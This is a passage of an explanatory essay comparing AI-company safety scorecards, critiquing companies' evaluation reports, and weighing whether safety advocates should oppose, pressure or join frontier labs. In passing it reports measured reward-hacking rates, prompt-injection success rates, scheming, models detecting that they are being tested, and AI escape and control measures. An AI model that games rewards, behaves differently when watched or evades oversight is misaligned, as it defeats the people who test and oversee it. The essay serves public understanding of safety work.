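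The Future of Life Institute wants its index to change what companies do through what it calls "reputational pressure". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. This pressure is useful if companies improve their practices, but a company can also raise its grade by publishing more documents. The institute's website lists ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of these suggestions, such as restoring a promise to pause, would be hard to follow. The easier ones, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, are worth doing but are weak evidence of a company's priorities, because a company indifferent to societal risk could do them just as easily.

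Readers should also check the index's tables before quoting its summary. According to the summary, no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, which suggests that at least one company earned that grade, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text. These mistakes do not affect the ranking, but they make the summary slightly more favorable to the companies than the reviewers' grades were.

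### Do other scorecards agree?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, built AI Lab Watch to score companies only on extreme risks. He has not updated it since September 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scored 0 per cent on any criterion its framework did not mention and 100 per cent on any where its measures were exemplary. SaferAI revised its ratings again in July 2026.

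| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 27% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 21% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 5% | 22% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 3% | 18% |

All three put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies, and none considers any company's efforts adequate. They differ on the middle of the ranking, where SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and the others put it far behind. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few firm commitments in its policies. A rating of frameworks measures what companies promise, so it can rank a company higher for promising more even if it does less.

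Stein-Perlman's ranking depends more on his weights than the institute's ranking does on its domain weights. Anthropic earned most of its 27 per cent by testing its models for dangerous abilities and by publishing and supporting safety research. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on preventing scheming (when a model pretends to be aligned while undermining safety measures), on preparing to protect its models from the most capable thieves, and on planning. If only those three categories counted, with their relative weights unchanged, Google DeepMind would lead with about 10 per cent to Anthropic's 5. Both scores are dismal, but someone worried most about losing control of AI could reasonably have ranked Google DeepMind first in 2025. Stein-Perlman warns that his scores and weights are largely judgement calls and that he stands by his words more than his numbers.

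Anthropic's three first places are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the scorecards share sources. The institute took its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, and it drew on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. Its reviewers did their own grading, but all three scorecards relied on many of the same company documents, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage on all of them. Their agreement deserves more weight than a single scorecard, but much less than three independent investigations would.

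A fourth scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, shows that a company can be very open about ordinary matters while saying little about catastrophic risk. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score what companies disclose about their main models, including their training data, computing power and effects after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies. xAI tied for the lowest score among those reported, with 14, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. IBM scored 95 but had missed the deadline for the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

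None of these scorecards certifies that a company's products are safe, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point about the institute's grades. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes its results on 17 benchmarks. On reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

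Google did best on a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded only 2.3 per cent of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon model and 2.5 per cent against Carbon. Both are newer and larger than Flash, the Google model that was nearly the worst on the other test. A company's position can therefore depend on which product and which danger the testers choose. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it is developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly.

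### Test reports that do not support their conclusions

All the scorecards that cover risk depend partly on companies' reports of their own safety tests. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on their models' dangerous abilities. He concluded that the reports mostly don't support the companies' claims (AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

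A company that claims a model is too weak to be dangerous needs to decide which test results would indicate danger, get the best performance it can out of the model, and show that the model's results fell short of that level. Stein-Perlman found that companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking, where the models often did well. He also thought the companies underestimated their models by not getting the best performance out of them, and did not give outsiders enough information to tell by how much.

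OpenAI reported, for example, that its o3 model did so well on one biology test that the test was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not crossed its threshold for high risk. That could have been true, since answering questions is easier than making a weapon. But OpenAI did not explain how it got from the scores to the conclusion, or which scores would have changed its mind.

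Outside testing does not necessarily solve the problem. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports, found that most left out important facts about the testers, such as their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Without those facts, a reader cannot tell a thorough independent test from a brief one by a company's business partner. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends that developers disclose more about their chemical and biological tests.

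Companies have improved some of this since 2025. The institute's reviewers found that the three leading companies now test versions of their models that do not refuse requests, and give those models tools that help them perform well. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for misalignment and AI research ability. But no company had run a trial comparing people who use its flagship model with people who work without it, to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. Such trials address the question that OpenAI's biology scores left open.

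The companies' claims have also become harder to check. As models show more dangerous knowledge in tests, companies rely less on arguing that a model is incapable of harm and more on arguing that it is well behaved or well guarded. A post from Redwood Research argues that companies overstate the reliability of alignment tests, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested.

A published test report is therefore weak evidence in a company's favour, like the framework that multiplied the odds by 1.2. It should not count as evidence that the model is safe unless the results show it. Readers who lack the expertise to judge the tests can still check whether the company states what result would have led it to call the model dangerous. If it doesn't, the report's conclusion is only the company's opinion.

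## Should safety advocates oppose the companies, press them or join them?

Someone who thinks a frontier company does net harm still has to decide how to treat it. A safety researcher might take a job there to limit the damage, while a legislator might vote to restrict the same company even if they consider it the best of its group. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he supports the right kind of global ban on developing superintelligence until people know far better how to do it safely.

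### Treating the companies as adversaries

Scott Alexander compared AI companies to the fossil fuel industry and asked whether safety advocates should act more like environmentalists. They could shame the companies, show mild disapproval of friends who take jobs advancing AI capabilities, and lobby for burdensome regulation. He pointed to the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as hostile rules that effectively stopped both industries.

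He still advised against it. Shaming works only on companies whose leaders or staff can feel shame, and in 2022 he thought that meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence to be built by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a 30-year delay might change the answer, because alignment research could be transformed in that time.

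Whether stopping a careful company reduces the risk depends on how long the delay lasts and how much less careful the next company is. Suppose a careful company would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 30 per cent, and each extra year of preparation lowers the chance by two points (all invented numbers). If the careless company takes the lead after a four-year delay, the risk is 22 per cent, higher than if the careful company had continued. A six-year delay brings it down to 18 per cent. American frontier companies are now rarely more than a few months apart, so on these numbers a campaign that stopped only the most careful one would raise the risk.

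Alexander also thought advocates had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and were willing to discuss common policies. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and a campaign against their profession might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Advocates who want to oppose the companies say the danger comes from a few firms' power to make decisions for everyone without anyone's consent. People who fear extinction and people who fear biased or intrusive AI disagree about what the technology will do, but both have reason to limit that power and could campaign together. Supporters of this approach point to solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), whose development they say small, poorly funded coalitions have held up for at least a decade.

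This reply answers part of Alexander's objection, because a law won by a broad coalition would bind careless companies as well as careful ones. But it would not bind China, which he considered the biggest problem. Geoengineering was also easier to oppose, since nobody was earning tens of billions of dollars a year from it.

Events since 2022 have weakened the case for staying friendly with the companies. OpenAI closed two of its safety teams in 2024, so advocates have less to lose there than Alexander supposed. But he was right to worry about which companies would be shamed. The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 condemned the company that ranks first on the scorecards, partly for failing to live up to its own claims. A company that never made such claims can't be accused of hypocrisy, so this kind of criticism rewards the companies that promised least. Advocates can avoid this by making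 the same demand of every company.

### Small demands, one company at a time

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI focus too much on government and too little on individual companies. He drew this lesson from farm animal campaigns. When Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, became interested in the subject, many advocates were protesting with fake blood or handing out leaflets urging people to go vegan, and probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Lewis Bollard, whom it hired to lead this work, favoured asking companies for specific changes, such as buying only cage-free eggs.

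Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* explains how such a campaign works. Advocates ask a company for a meeting about where its eggs come from. If the company agrees to change, they help it draw up a plan. If it refuses, the alliance mobilises nearly 100 member organisations against it. Karnofsky recalls that ten protesters could be enough, and that pledges came quickly once a few companies had given in. Open Philanthropy is confident that the companies would not have made these pledges without the advocates, but it funded some of the campaigns and therefore has an interest in believing this.

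He guesses that companies have kept about half of the pledges, maybe more. *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*, an index of forum posts, lists a May 2024 report that puts the share at 89 per cent, counting only cage-free commitments due by the end of 2023. That figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, which campaigns for the pledges. Advocates also have to keep pushing after they win a pledge. Humane World for Animals says McDonald's repeatedly promised to stop using narrow crates for pregnant pigs but moved too slowly, so the group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The group has reported some progress since.

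Karnofsky says the method works only when a change is cheap for the company and has a non-trivial benefit for the animals. Campaigners also have to accept improving a situation without making it good. He doesn't think this can replace regulation, but a great many interested parties fight over every line of a law.

He expects more of the work in AI to go into deciding what to ask for. Someone inside a company can try an idea, find the many ways it fails, and fix them until it is cheap enough for others to copy. He also thinks AI companies would find it easier than food companies to ignore a picket. Press coverage might do more, because it affects how employees feel about the company and so how well it recruits.

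The record of AI pledges supports his condition that the request be specific and easy for the company to meet. OpenAI stopped using shares to silence departing staff after a public outcry, and Google added detail to a thin safety report after experts criticised it. Both changes were easy to make, and outsiders could check them. Companies have a worse record on more demanding promises. OpenAI's safety team never received the computing power it expected, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Such pressure therefore seems likely to win better reports, more outside testing and stronger protection for whistleblowers, but not a long halt.

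Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can see whether hens are in cages, but nobody outside a company can easily tell whether it has tested a model honestly. A good request should therefore include a way to check compliance, such as a published, audited figure.

Wiblin, the interviewer, offered xAI as a counterexample. Its chatbot, Grok, had called itself Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Despite wide press coverage, the company carried on and, as far as Wiblin knew, kept hiring. Karnofsky answered that some food companies also resist pressure, and that xAI at least had a safety policy. A year later, xAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index had fallen to an F, which makes his reply look weaker.

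Holdouts also do more damage in AI than in farming, because one careless AI company might endanger everyone, while a hen in a cage-free barn is better off whatever other farms do. Karnofsky answers that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police officers, for example, face many more constraints than criminals, yet most places have law and order. If the leading companies took even modest precautions, he would expect their AI systems to help detect and stop a dangerous one built by someone else.

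Wiblin named cases where this could fail. Biological weapons may favour the attacker, and a reckless company might gain a sudden, decisive lead. Karnofsky accepts that there is a problem if the careless companies are ahead, but thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. If he is right, campaigners should start with the leading companies. His argument also gives a careful company another reason to stay in the lead, but any company that wants to race can use it as an excuse.

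### Which jobs reduce the risk?

80,000 Hours divides jobs at frontier companies by their main effect. Some jobs aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including alignment research, some governance work, writing and applying safety frameworks, and protecting model weights from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks people can do good in these jobs even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. They may also do better work there than outside, because they have stronger models, more computing power and easier access to the people who run the systems.

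The large majority of jobs mainly help the company succeed. These include building more powerful models, but the guide also lists marketing, fundraising, human resources and sales. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. The boundary isn't always clear from a job title. Governance staff, for instance, may help write useful laws, but they also help a company shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

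Applicants for harmful jobs often say that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. 80,000 Hours finds this replaceability argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably get less done. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that able people are scarce, in which case each additional hire increases the work that gets done. Rogero objects that anyone who relies on this argument is betting humanity's future on being no better at the job than the next engineer.

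A related argument is that one person hardly matters. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000, and might learn enough to help safety much more later. But a small share of a very large harm can still be large. If the work of those 6,000 people raised the chance of extinction by six percentage points (an invented figure), each person's equal share would be 0.001 points, or 80,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. The same arithmetic makes a small contribution to safety very valuable, so the adviser could still be right, but not because 1/6,000 is small. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

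### Raising the alarm or changing course from inside

Some people want to join a company to warn the world if something goes badly wrong. Rogero sympathises but doubts that a new recruit could do it. Companies will probably restrict their most alarming findings to senior staff, and more tightly as the stakes rise. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because a company that can't legally fire them can still move them away from sensitive work. Fear of wasting that chance may make them wait too long. There may also be no single moment of obvious danger, and evidence that seems conclusive to an expert may not persuade a politician.

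OpenAI's experience fits the last of these objections. Its managers did not grasp the importance of the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and employees can hardly blow the whistle on something their own company has not understood. Insiders have had more success against wrongdoing that is clear from written documents. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped end a practice that anyone could understand by reading the terms, though he was leaving the company at the time.

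Rogero is even more doubtful that employees can change a company's direction. They would have to gain influence without coming to think like their colleagues, push the company against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. He thinks people tried this at OpenAI and lost. 80,000 Hours is slightly more hopeful, especially about small companies, where an employee can become part of the organisation's conscience, but it still says influencing the culture should not be a main reason for taking a job.

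### Ten people at a careless company

An employee may be able to make a company safer without changing its direction. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, imagines a company in a hurry that talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. He thinks ten employees who do take it seriously could reduce the danger substantially.

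The ten would have little money or influence, so they could use only measures that the company would find easier to tolerate than to fight. He imagines them with 3 per cent of its computing power. The company would soon drop any safeguard that made other people's work harder, so the ten would have to handle the complicated parts themselves. They could gather evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI system to escape, and do some alignment research. Safety researchers elsewhere, who would greatly outnumber them, could help by developing methods that need few resources.

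Commenters thought he was too optimistic. One estimated that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would get 0.3 per cent of the computing power, less than their 1 per cent share of the researchers, because managers would value their work less than other projects. The same commenter argued that almost every useful safeguard would change other people's work, but later accepted that the team could monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. Another pointed out that 3 per cent of a large company's computing power might exceed what OpenAI promised its safety team, which was a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 total. Others feared that the company would keep information from the ten or stop hiring people like them.

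The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides of the argument about joining. Ten determined people might have got OpenAI to run its existing monitoring system on the tests that went wrong. But OpenAI employed many safety staff at the time, and the system still wasn't running on those tests.

Shlegeris usually advises worried employees to stay at a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place that one more adds much less. 80,000 Hours instead steers applicants towards companies that acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them. A recruit to such a company is more likely to get computing power and support, but less likely to do work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Joining a careless company with few safety researchers therefore does more good than joining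 a careful one with many only if the careless company lets its researchers do useful work.

### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. He expected to be well suited to the work, and he wanted direct experience of the problems he had written about for years. He was not sure Anthropic was the best place for him.

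In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith gives a serious argument against his own job. Telling an AI system not to take over the world is easy, the argument goes, and most of the danger may come from systems that disobey. If so, improving the instructions does little good. He has some sympathy with this argument but still thinks the work is worth trying.

He also thinks it can be right to work at a company that does net harm. As a first approximation, he says, employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so people at a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular job can counteract that harm. He knows safety researchers at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic, and believes they are doing good and breaking no moral rule by working there.

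Some advocates think the priority should be to restrain the companies, and that outsiders can do this best because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but replies that somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, since that is the purpose of a delay, and that companies can strengthen the case for restraint by publishing evidence of danger. This depends on their willingness to publish it, and Carlsmith is wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses.

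His conditions for joining may be more useful to other applicants than his conclusion. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he would need approval only to write about his work there. He says he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. He also tries to make sure he can afford to leave, although he accepts shares.

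A commenter objected to the shares, arguing that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith replied that safety staff might be paid the same amount in cash, though he did not commit to this. That would remove much of the conflict of interest without making safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs.

Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI risk, which may encourage groupthink and make outsiders less willing to criticise the company. Carlsmith has no good answer to this concern and accepts that he made the problem worse by joining.

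### Two offers from one company

Suppose a security engineer and a sales manager have job offers from the same company. Calling the company "bad by default" could mean that it does net harm, that taking part is wrong no matter how little difference one person makes, or that outsiders should presume it harmful until it shows otherwise.

If the company does net harm, the sales manager should probably decline the job, because the revenue he brings in will help pay for the next model. He adds less revenue if someone else would take the job, but he may still add some. Suppose he would sell $20 million worth of services a year. If he declined, the job would stay empty for three months, and then the runner-up would sell at a rate of $18 million a year, or $13.5 million in the remaining nine months. By accepting, he would add $6.5 million in the first year, about a third of what he sells.

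The engineer can reasonably accept the job. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is good however irresponsible the company is, and the break-ins of summer 2026 showed what weak test environments can lead to. But she too adds less than the job suggests, because the runner-up would also have protected the models. She could even do harm if better security led the managers to build something they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

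If taking part is wrong regardless of the difference one person makes, the sales manager is in a worse position, because he can no longer be excused on the grounds that somebody else would have sold the $13.5 million. Whether the engineer should refuse depends on what counts as taking part. Rogero would tell her to refuse to work for any company that is trying to build AGI. Under Karnofsky's littering test, the sales manager's job is wrong but hers is not. If every salesperson who feared AI refused such jobs, the companies would have somewhat less money for scaling, whereas if every worried security engineer refused, the models would be easier to steal and more likely to escape. Someone who thinks no private company may impose such a risk on everyone could still tell her not to help one, even to reduce the risk.

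If the company is merely presumed harmful, both the sales manager and the engineer need evidence to justify working there, but he needs much more than she does. He will strengthen everything the company does, so he needs good reason to trust its leaders, its plans and its record under pressure. She needs to know only that her team has a budget, that it can stop an unsafe test and that managers have listened to it before. She should also watch for changes to the job, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to apply for other roles. If her manager later asks her to make the company's agents faster instead of safer, she will need the same evidence as the sales manager.
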